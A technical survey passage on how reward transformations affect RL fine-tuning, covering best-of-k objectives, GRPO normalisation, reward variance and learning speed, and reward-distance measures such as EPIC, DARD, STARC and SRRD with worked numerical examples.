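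The next step applies a function to the calibrated reward, chosen to suit the sampling procedure. If users will see a single sample, the calibrated reward can be used unchanged. Training on its logarithm instead teaches a model to imitate best-of-$n$ sampling with one sample. At $\beta$ = 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36, the same as best-of-two sampling. Balashankar and colleagues also derive functions for models whose users will take the best of $n$ samples, and for models facing attackers who keep trying until they get a harmful response. With these functions, their method beat other training methods by 3–8% in win rate after sampling.

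### Rewarding success in several attempts

For right-or-wrong answers, the multiplier of Matrenok and colleagues, $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, serves the goal of at least one success in $k$ attempts. It is the slope of that chance, $1-(1-p)^k$, at the trained success rate $p^*$, so extra success is worth less on prompts that the model already solves. Leaving the rewards alone and giving each prompt its own KL coefficient has the same effect:

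$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}}.$$

The trained success rate $p^*$ appears on the right, so we have to solve for it from the reference success rate $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1} = \beta\,\log\frac{p^*\,(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{p_{\text{ref}}\,(1-p^*)}.$$

The left side decreases in $p^*$ and the right side increases, so the equation has exactly one solution. The table gives the solution for a hard prompt and an easy one, with four attempts and $\beta$ = 1.

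| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the reference policy | 1% | 90% |
| Effective KL coefficient | 0.38 | about 250 |
| Success rate after training for four attempts | 12.7% | 90.04% |
| Success rate after ordinary training | 2.7% | 96.1% |
| Chance of a success in four attempts, trained for four | 42% | 99.99% |
| Chance of a success in four attempts, ordinary training | 10% | over 99.99% |

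On the easy prompt four attempts almost always include a success already, so the objective leaves the model practically unchanged there.

Matrenok and colleagues trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on the MATH dataset and tested them on the 2026 AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Training for one attempt generally gave the best single-attempt results, but its advantage over the starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training for two or four attempts usually reduced single-attempt accuracy somewhat but gave better results than training for one attempt when the models had more attempts. After a one-off sampling of 30 responses per prompt, which took about 5% of the time of a training run, the method needs only one new response per prompt at each training step. It matched a dedicated algorithm that needs at least $k$ responses per prompt at each step.

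If rewards are graded, such as the share of tests that a program passes, no single coefficient per prompt is enough. The equivalent reward is then

$$S(r) = k\int_{-\infty}^{r} F(u)^{k-1}\,du,$$

where $F(u)$ is the share of the trained policy's responses with a reward of at most $u$. Its slope is small for poor responses and approaches $k$ for the best ones, since a response counts only if it beats the other attempts. The log-sigmoid curve bends the other way. The next table applies each map to the running example at $\beta$ = 1, with the rewards shifted so that A has zero.

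| Reward used in training | Rewards of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0, 1, 2 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
| Log-sigmoid with B as reference | 0, 0.62, 1.00 | 0.312, 0.348, 0.339 |
| Calibrated | 0, 0.40, 0.65 | 0.376, 0.336, 0.288 |
| For the best of two attempts | 0, 0.52, 1.55 | 0.258, 0.259, 0.484 |

Part of the difference between the rows comes from the overall size of the rewards, which a team could offset by adjusting $\beta$. No value of $\beta$ would remove the difference in the ratio of the gaps. The gap from B to C is about 0.6 times the gap from A to B for the log-sigmoid and calibrated rewards, and twice as large for two attempts.

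*Reward clipping*, which replaces every reward above a cap with the cap, is a cruder form of diminishing returns. It creates ties, so it can change even the results of best-of-n sampling. With a cap of 1 in the example, B and C tie, and C's share in best-of-two sampling falls from 36% to 30% if ties are broken at random. After fine-tuning at $\beta$ = 1, B and C keep their original odds of 3 to 2, and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.269, 0.439 and 0.292. If a prompt's offset puts all its responses above the cap, they all get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

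### What group normalisation cancels

Many teams train with GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and standardises their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standardised rewards $A_i$ serve as the advantages in the update. If a group contains A, A, B and C, the rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2 become −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Multiplying every reward by 10 and adding 5 gives the same four advantages. The update therefore ignores any offset and any positive scale, even if they differ between prompts.

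GRPO standardises the reward but not the usual KL penalty, which is a separate term. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that with large groups, dividing the reward by its standard deviation $\sigma$ is equivalent to leaving the reward undivided and changing the KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma$. This coefficient differs between prompts and changes as the policy changes.

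The harmless changes therefore differ from those under the ordinary objective. Doubling the rewards has no effect, and doubling both the rewards and $\beta$, which is harmless under the ordinary objective, has the same effect as doubling $\beta$ alone. Standardisation also cancels deliberate scaling, as Matrenok and colleagues show for their multiplier on right-or-wrong rewards. To keep such a multiplier, a team has to apply it after standardising, put it into the KL coefficient or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

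With groups of two, the normalised advantages depend only on the ranking. The better response always gets 1 and the worse one −1, so raising B's reward to 1.9 makes no difference. When rewards take only two values, any increasing map also leaves the advantages unchanged, whatever the group size, because it amounts to a shift and a rescaling.

### How normalisation changes the optimum

For right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the current success rate. The effective KL coefficient is half of $\beta$ at a success rate of 50%, 0.3 times $\beta$ at 10% or 90%, and 0.1 times $\beta$ at 1% or 99%. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses what happens when training repeatedly finds the best policy for the current standard deviation and then recomputes it. The success rate $p_n$ after round $n$ satisfies

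$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

With normalised rewards and $\beta$ = 1, a prompt's success rate that starts at 10% under the reference policy rises to 76%, falls to 53%, and settles at 45%. The ordinary objective would raise it to 23%. A success rate that starts at 90% rises to 99.6% and then to practically 100%, compared with 96% under the ordinary objective. As the success rate approaches 100%, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty no longer constrains the policy. By contrast, training for success over several attempts barely changes the policy on easy prompts.

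Mroueh proves that if this process settles at a success rate, that rate is above the reference rate. In a test on school-level maths problems, the success rate of a model with half a billion parameters rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rates on some problems rose quickly to 100%, while others oscillated, as the formula predicts they can. The rates barely changed on problems that the model never solved at the start.

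The form of the penalty matters as well. Vojnovic and Yun show that the estimate of the KL divergence in the original GRPO has the gradient of the divergence with its arguments swapped. For a question with two possible answers and a large group, the better answer then ends up with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta^2},$$

as long as the reference policy gives it at all. At $\beta$ = 0.04, the default they cite from a widely used training library, this is 99.8%. It applies however small the difference in reward is. Under the ordinary objective with the same $\beta$, a difference of 0.001 would raise the odds of the better answer by only 2.5%.

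Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, together with a KL penalty in the usual direction, gives the ordinary objective, except that the reward is multiplied by $1-1/G$, where $G$ is the group size, because the group mean includes the response itself. With groups of eight, this is like raising $\beta$ by a seventh.

Some implementations subtract the KL penalty from each response's reward before standardising. The standard deviation then divides the reward and the penalty alike, so it cannot shift the balance between them on a prompt. With large groups and a flexible policy, the average update is still zero at the ordinary optimum, but training approaches that optimum at a different speed on each prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) nevertheless treats subtracting the penalty first as an error, on the grounds that it changes the objective that normalised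 training pursues.

### The weight of each prompt

Even without a KL penalty, dividing by the standard deviation changes which prompts training favours. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is the success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of $p$ itself. A small gain in $p$ is therefore weighted by the slope of this function, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 4.6 at a success rate of 5% or 95% and 2 at 50%, so the division favours very easy and very hard prompts.

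*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) appears to find the reverse, that prompts with middling success rates dominate the updates, but the two papers use different baselines. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the update to the log-odds of success is $p(1-p)$ without division by the standard deviation, which is 5.3 times as large at 50% as at 5%. With the division, the update is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the ratio falls to 2.3, so prompts with middling success rates still get the largest updates, but by a smaller margin.

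These weights would not affect the final policy if the network could treat every prompt separately, there were no KL penalty and training ran to convergence. In practice, prompts share parameters, so improving the policy on one prompt can make it worse on another.

Dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch does not by itself favour some prompts over others, because it acts like the same change in $\beta$ for every prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) includes this option in its comparison and notes that only per-prompt normalisation adapts to each prompt.

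How much the division matters in practice seems to depend on the setting. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for variety. In a case with two surviving answers and groups of four, the division moves the predicted resting point of training from a probability of 0.875 to 0.686. A model with 9 billion parameters trained with the division ended at 0.695. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports little effect in a model with 1 billion parameters trained on school-level maths, where accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the division and 52.6% in the standard run. These runs lasted only 80 steps and every variant was still improving, so the result is weak evidence of where the variants would end up.

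Normalisation removes offsets and scales from a reward but preserves its ranking, so any bias in the ranking remains. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) discusses prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. If a reward model scores every response to one version higher by the same amount, GRPO cancels the difference. But if it scores a warm tone higher for one group and a plain list higher for another, GRPO trains the policy to answer the two groups differently. One remedy the paper considers is to reward the policy for getting equal average rewards on both versions. The offset then matters again, because a gap in the averages may come from the prompts rather than the responses. The paper therefore also develops a variant that scores both sets of responses under the same prompt.

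### Equal rankings, unequal learning speed

Training usually stops long before it reaches an optimum, so two rewards with the same optimum can produce different models. Without a KL penalty, raising B's reward from 1 to 1.9 still leaves "always C" as the best policy. But a policy-gradient step changes each response's logit (its score before normalising) in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The steps are 0.09 for B and 0.26 for C with the original rewards, and 0.28 for B and 0.21 for C with the edited ones. Training on the edited rewards therefore favours B at first, and a short run could end with a model that mostly answers B.

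Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over the initial model's responses. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. The result assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but it applies to increases in the true reward as well as in the reward used in training.

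A correct ranking does not guarantee enough variance. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1.98, 1.99 and 2, and a terrible response that the model gives once in a million attempts has a reward of 0. The ranking is perfect and the rewards span the same range as before, but the variance falls from 0.61 to less than 0.0001. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while training on an almost completely inaccurate one quickly improves the true reward. The inaccurate reward only has to be much higher for one good response than for the others.

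The experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a strong reward model as the true reward. Weaker reward models were trained on the strong model's judgements, and another was made by compressing the gaps between true reward values without changing their ranking. All rewards were on a common scale.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Pairs of the model's own responses ranked correctly |
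|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from responses in an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even the uncompressed true reward did worse than a learned one during the first couple of passes through the data. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

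Accuracy matters more in longer runs. When training used a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall as the model exploited errors in the learned reward. Models trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less divergence from the starting model.

Reward variance depends on the model being trained as well as on the reward, because the same reward can give clearly different scores to one model's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another.

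Dividing by the group's standard deviation counteracts low variance, because standardised rewards have a variance of 1 unless every response in the group gets the same reward. It also enlarges differences that are just noise in the reward model. If the rewards in a group differ by only 0.001, GRPO updates the model as strongly as if they differed by 1.

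## Distances between reward functions

The results so far show whether two rewards are equivalent for some purpose. A reward learned from data is almost never exactly equivalent to the intended one, so people also need to know how far apart the two are.

Most of the proposed distances are computed in three steps. *Canonicalisation* replaces each reward with one fixed representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping. Normalisation then removes differences in scale, and an ordinary distance or correlation compares the resulting rewards.

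The result is a *pseudometric*. It is never negative, it is zero from any reward function to itself, and it is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, so going from $R_1$ to $R_3$ directly is never longer than going through $R_2$. Unlike a metric, a pseudometric can be zero between two different objects. We want this here because doubling a reward function changes its values but not how it ranks policies, so the distance between the original and its double should be zero.

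### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first distance of this kind, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It needs a distribution over states and another over actions, which the user chooses. The canonical version of a reward $R$ is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')],$$

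where $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from the distribution over states and $A$ is a draw from the distribution over actions. The second term is the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, and the third subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one. The last term is a constant.

The table shows what happens to each term if we shape $R$ with a potential $\Phi$. The average potential over states is $m$.

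| Term | Amount that shaping adds |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')]$ | $\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ | $-\gamma m + \Phi(s)$ |
| $-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$ | $-\gamma^2 m + \gamma m$ |

The right-hand column adds up to zero for any $\Phi$, so a reward and its shaped version have the same canonical form. The cancellation requires $S$ and $S'$ to have the same distribution, because otherwise their average potentials would differ.

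EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a *coverage distribution*, which says how much each possible combination of state, action and next state counts. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

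We can compute it for three rewards in the two-state room with the reliable heater. The first is the original reward, the second is the original shaped with a potential of 5 for the comfortable state, and the third comes from the earlier table of rewards that keep "always on" optimal but change the policy order. Each reward depends only on where a step starts and ends, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and all distributions are uniform.

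| Step | Original | Shaped | Third reward | Canonical form of the first two | Canonical form of the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold to comfortable | 1 | 5.5 | −15 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Cold to cold | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.875 |
| Comfortable to comfortable | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Comfortable to cold | 0 | −5 | 17 | −0.5 | −0.375 |

Under the shaped reward, the average reward is −2.25 for leaving the comfortable state, 2.75 for leaving the cold state and 0.25 overall. The canonical reward for the first step is therefore 5.5 − 0.9 × 2.25 − 2.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.5.

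The distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0. The third reward's canonical form has a correlation of 0.93 with those of the other two, which gives a distance of 0.19. Without canonicalisation, the third reward would have a correlation of −0.64 with the original and a distance of 0.90, so the two would appear nearly opposite.

The triangle inequality is useful if the true reward takes a lot of resources to evaluate. Gleave and colleagues suggest evaluating it a limited number of times and building a proxy that takes fewer resources. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, any learned reward within 0.1 of the proxy is within 0.15 of the true one.

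### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Let $\pi_A$ be optimal for $R_A$ and $\pi_B$ optimal for $R_B$. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of using $\pi_B$ when $R_A$ is the true reward satisfies

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $\|R_A\|_2$ is the root-mean-square size of $R_A$ over the coverage distribution. The constant $K$ measures how well that distribution covers what the two policies do. At every point in time, the probability that either policy takes a given step must be at most $K$ times the step's share of the coverage distribution. If a policy takes a step that the coverage distribution leaves out, no $K$ is large enough and there is no guarantee.

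EPIC does not use the transition probabilities, so the same distance gives a bound for untested environments, although $K$ may differ between them. With finitely many states and uniform coverage, $K$ is at most the number of combinations of state, action and next state. Leaving out implausible combinations makes $K$ smaller and the bound tighter.

The bound can be very loose. The room has eight combinations, and "always on" soon repeats a single one, so $K$ is 8. For the original and third rewards, the bound on regret is 171. No policy in this room can have a regret above 10, and the actual regret is 0 because the two rewards share an optimal policy. The distance would have to be below about 0.011 for the bound to fall below 10. The theorem still guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, as long as $K$ stays bounded.

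No matching lower bound on regret holds in every environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero however different the rewards are.

### Gridworlds and a maze

In a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues compared a reward with few non-zero values to a rescaled, shaped version of it. The two look quite different, but the EPIC distance between them was 0. The distance was 0.27 between two other rewards, Path and Cliff, which have the same optimal policy if moves always succeed. If the agent can slip, the best policy under Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from a square with a penalty of 4, and the best policy under Path does not. Training a policy in the grid without slipping would not reveal this difference.

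A simpler idea is to correlate the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. This works if all episodes start in the same state, but otherwise shaping can distort the result. Suppose we shape two unrelated rewards with the same very large potential in one of several starting states. Every return from that state then falls by the same large amount under both rewards, and the correlation approaches 1. In a task where an agent moves along a line, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. Another alternative searches for the closest pair of equivalent rewards. It gave 0.58 for the same two rewards because the search was inexact, and the full set of comparisons took 31 hours, compared with less than two for EPIC.

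The main test used a maze in which the agent steers around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned one reward by regression on reward labels, one from comparisons of trajectories, and two with versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions: steps taken by a policy acting at random, steps taken by an expert, and a mixture. It also gives the true return of new policies trained on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

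| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
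| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC distance ranks the four learned rewards in the same order under every coverage distribution. It clearly separates the two that work from the two that don't, even in the changed maze, which was not used to compute the distances. It does not reliably rank the two good rewards, since the one learned from comparisons is further from the true reward but led to a better policy in the changed maze.

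The policies that AIRL trained together with its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed. The rewards were apparently reasonable along the routes the first policies took but wrong elsewhere, so testing only those policies would have missed the problem.

### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward in the table, Mirage, to have misleadingly small distances from the true reward. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The spot is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, so a policy acting at random rarely gets there, and the expert has no reason to go. Under the coverage distributions from these two policies, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned reward does, yet a policy trained on it does about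 as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward.

The distance is 0.397 under the mixture of expert and random moves. The mixture reveals the problem because the expert's moves get the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it away from the goal.

The result is consistent with the regret bound because $K$ would be very large: a policy that is optimal for Mirage stays near the spot, which has almost no weight in the first two distributions. (In a continuous maze, a measure of how far apart the distributions are replaces $K$.) But calculating $K$ requires knowing where the trained policy will go, and the distance was meant to avoid training one. Any test that only queries a reward likewise cannot detect what the reward does on steps the test does not include.

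### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC's averages pair each state with every other state, whether or not the agent could move between them. This makes the distance independent of the dynamics, but it also means that the distance between learned rewards depends on their values for impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No such step occurs in the training data, so the network's reward for it is arbitrary.

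An arbitrary reward for a single impossible step can distort EPIC's comparison of ordinary steps. Suppose a learned reward matches the original in the two-state room, except that it gives −1000 for the impossible step in which the heater is on and a cold room stays cold. That value changes the average reward for steps that start in the cold state, which EPIC uses to canonicalise the reward for every step. Even if the coverage distribution contains only possible steps, the distance from the original reward rises from 0 to 0.41.

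Wulfe and colleagues' remedy, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment. Its transformed reward is

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$ and $S''$ is a state that can follow $s'$. Shaping cancels as it does in EPIC. The last term still pairs $S'$ with a state that follows $s'$, so some of these steps may be impossible, but the two states are usually close together. In the room, the averages never include the step worth −1000, and the distance is 0.

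Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances, EPIC and DARD, in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent avoids bouncing balls on its way to a goal. In the other, Reacher, a robot arm moves to a target. One test reward was equivalent to the true reward on possible steps and returned random noise on impossible ones. In the bouncing-balls task, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.60 to 0.64 and its DARD distance was 0, and a policy trained on it did well.

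The table shows two learned rewards in Reacher, with coverage from random actions.

| Reward | DARD distance | EPIC distance | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the reward that produces the much worse policy as closer to the true reward. DARD ranks the two correctly, though a gap of 0.014 is small for so large a difference in return. When Wulfe and colleagues trained the regression model on randomly paired states as well, its EPIC distance fell to 0.027, which supports their view that impossible steps were the cause. DARD gave similar results with a learned model of the environment, except in Reacher with expert coverage, where errors in the model made distances too small.

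DARD compares each step with nearby ones, so it picks up mostly noise if nearby steps all have nearly the same reward, as in a robot task with short time steps and a smooth reward. It also has no known regret bound. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues add that the transformed reward is generally not a shaped version of the original. It is therefore unclear whether the two always rank policies in the same order.

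### STARC and the policy order

The EPIC and DARD distances ignore differences in shaping and scale. In a fixed environment, next-state redistribution also preserves the order of policies, so a distance meant to reflect that order should ignore redistribution too. Skalse and colleagues define a family of such distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics.

A STARC metric uses a canonicalisation function $c$ that is linear, changes a reward only by shaping and redistribution, and gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in those ways. To compare two rewards, the metric divides each canonicalised reward $c(R)$ by its size, unless $c(R)$ is zero everywhere, and measures the distance between the results. The user chooses how to measure size and distance. For example, size can be the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

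The most practical choice of $c$ is *value-adjusted levelling*,

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V_\pi(s) + \gamma V_\pi(S')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, $V_\pi$ is its value function under $R$, and the next state $S'$ follows the environment's transition probabilities. Averaging over next states removes redistribution. Shaping lowers $V_\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, which cancels the terms that it adds to the reward. The result is the advantage of action $a$ over following $\pi$.

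For the original reward in the two-state room, a coin-flipping policy has a value of 5 in both states. The canonical reward is 1 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 for turning the heater on and −0.5 for leaving it off. These match EPIC's values because, in this example, the coin-flipping policy moves to each state half the time, as EPIC's uniform distribution assumes.

Skalse and colleagues judge distances by two properties. Let $W$ be the difference in return under $R_1$ between the best policy and the worst. A distance $d$ is *sound* if some constant $U$ satisfies

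$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,W\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for any two rewards, and any two policies such that $\pi_2$ has at least as high a return under $R_2$ as $\pi_1$ does.

The left side is the return lost under $R_1$ by switching to a policy that $R_2$ ranks at least as high. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small loss, relative to the range of returns available. A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, some such switch loses at least $L$ times the same product. Completeness also requires a distance of zero between any two rewards that each make all policies tie. With completeness, a large distance means that some switch causes a large loss relative to that range.

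Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete, and that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards give the same ordering of policies. Any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. Roughly, they all measure the angle between the directions in which the two rewards push a policy, counting only directions in which policies can differ.

### Why EPIC has a regret bound but is not sound

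EPIC's bound multiplies the distance by the size of the reward rather than the range of returns. The size of the reward can be very large even when the range of returns is small, because much of a reward may have no effect on behaviour.

We can see this in the two-state room with two opposite rewards. Let $R_1$ be 1 for arriving in the comfortable state and 0 for arriving in the cold state, and let $R_2$ be the reverse. Then set both to −1000 for the impossible step in which the heater is on and a cold room stays cold. This shared value dominates both canonical rewards, and with uniform coverage of all eight combinations of state, action and next state, the EPIC distance is about 0.001. Yet the best policy under $R_2$, which never turns the heater on, is the worst policy under $R_1$, where its return is 10 below the best, the full range of returns.

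EPIC's bound still holds because the root-mean-square size of $R_1$ is now 354, which makes the bound about 470. Making the shared value more negative brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero while the loss stays at 10, so no constant multiple $U$ of the distance can bound the loss. Value-adjusted levelling does not depend on the impossible step, so a STARC metric treats the two rewards as exact opposites.

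EPIC is not complete either. Skalse and colleagues prove that some pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank policies the same way under any dynamics. In one such pair, described earlier, the first reward gives 1 if turning on the heater in a cold room works and 0.5 if it fails, the second swaps these numbers, and both give zero for everything else. With uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between them is 0.36.

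EPIC was meant for comparisons that hold across environments, but a STARC distance applies only to the dynamics used to compute it. Someone who expects the heater to become unreliable should care about the value of −1000. Skalse and colleagues answer that a user can compute a STARC metric with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. The user must then be able to sample from that environment.

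### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances, made by combining different choices for canonicalisation, normalisation and measurement. They used 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they calculated the regret of optimising one reward when the other was the true one.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
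|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with value-adjusted levelling, same norms as EPIC | 0.856 |
| STARC with value-adjusted levelling, sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

With the other two parts held fixed, value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 cases. The other parts also mattered. EPIC's canonicalisation had a correlation of only 0.052 when combined with norms based on the largest single difference. A version of levelling that removes shaping but not redistribution sometimes did as well as the full version, but only with norms that give little weight to unlikely steps.

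These environments were small enough to calculate everything exactly. A second test used Reacher, where the distances had to be estimated from samples. On the scale used there, equivalent rewards should be 0 apart, unrelated ones about 1.41 and opposite ones 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0.897 |
| The true reward plus a second, less important target | 1.257 |
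| Random | 1.378 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.706 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but the estimate for two equivalent rewards is about 0.9 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues think this is because the calculation adds up absolute values, so all noise counts as distance. That would not explain why the estimate for the reversed reward is below 2. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both results, since they weaken any correlation and pull every estimate towards 1.41. Such estimates can still rank several rewards, but a user could not tell from a distance of 0.9 alone whether two rewards are equivalent.

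### Comparing rewards from few samples

Often the only data available are rewards for the steps that some agent took. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 states and so at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves only to neighbouring squares can take fewer than 400. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that the usual estimate of EPIC divides by the number of steps a complete dataset would contain, so the potentials no longer cancel when steps are missing.

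In an example with eight states and a constant reward under random shaping, the canonical reward of a given step should be the same in every trial. Its standard deviation across trials was 0 when every step was sampled, 2.84 when a third of the steps were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes its averages over states that actually follow one another in the data. Let $S_1$ follow $s'$ and $S_2$ follow $s$. Let $S_3$ be any starting point of a sampled step and $S_4$ a state that follows it. If $\bar R(X \to Y)$ is the average reward for moving from $X$ to $Y$, the terms that EPIC and DARD would use become

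$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\bar R(s' \to S_1) - \bar R(s \to S_2) - \gamma\,\bar R(S_3 \to S_4).$$

These four groups of states have different average potentials, so some shaping is left over. SRRD removes it with four more terms,

$$\gamma^2\big(\bar R(S_1 \to S_5) - \bar R(S_4 \to S_5)\big) + \gamma\big(\bar R(S_3 \to S_6) - \bar R(S_2 \to S_6)\big),$$

where $S_5$ follows $S_1$ and $S_6$ follows $S_2$. The distance between the resulting rewards comes from their correlation, as in EPIC.

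The terms for moving from $S_4$ to $S_5$ and from $S_3$ to $S_6$ may still require steps that nobody sampled. Nyanhongo and colleagues bound the resulting error, assuming that few other steps are missing. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, the relative error they define is at most $M/(3Z)$ for SRRD, $2M/(3Z)$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. But this measure divides the leftover shaping by the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD and EPIC. Without that division, SRRD and DARD would have the same bound.

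The experiments are better evidence for SRRD. In two simulated tasks on a 20-by-20 grid, Nyanhongo and colleagues drew separate samples from a reward and a shaped version of it, between which the correct distance is 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer samples than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did barely better than correlating the raw rewards.

A second experiment tried to identify agents from the rewards behind their behaviour by finding the most similar rewards among labelled examples. It covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. For example, SRRD's accuracy was 76.5% with StarCraft game scores as rewards, compared with 69.5% for DARD, 67.4% for EPIC and 65.5% for raw correlation.

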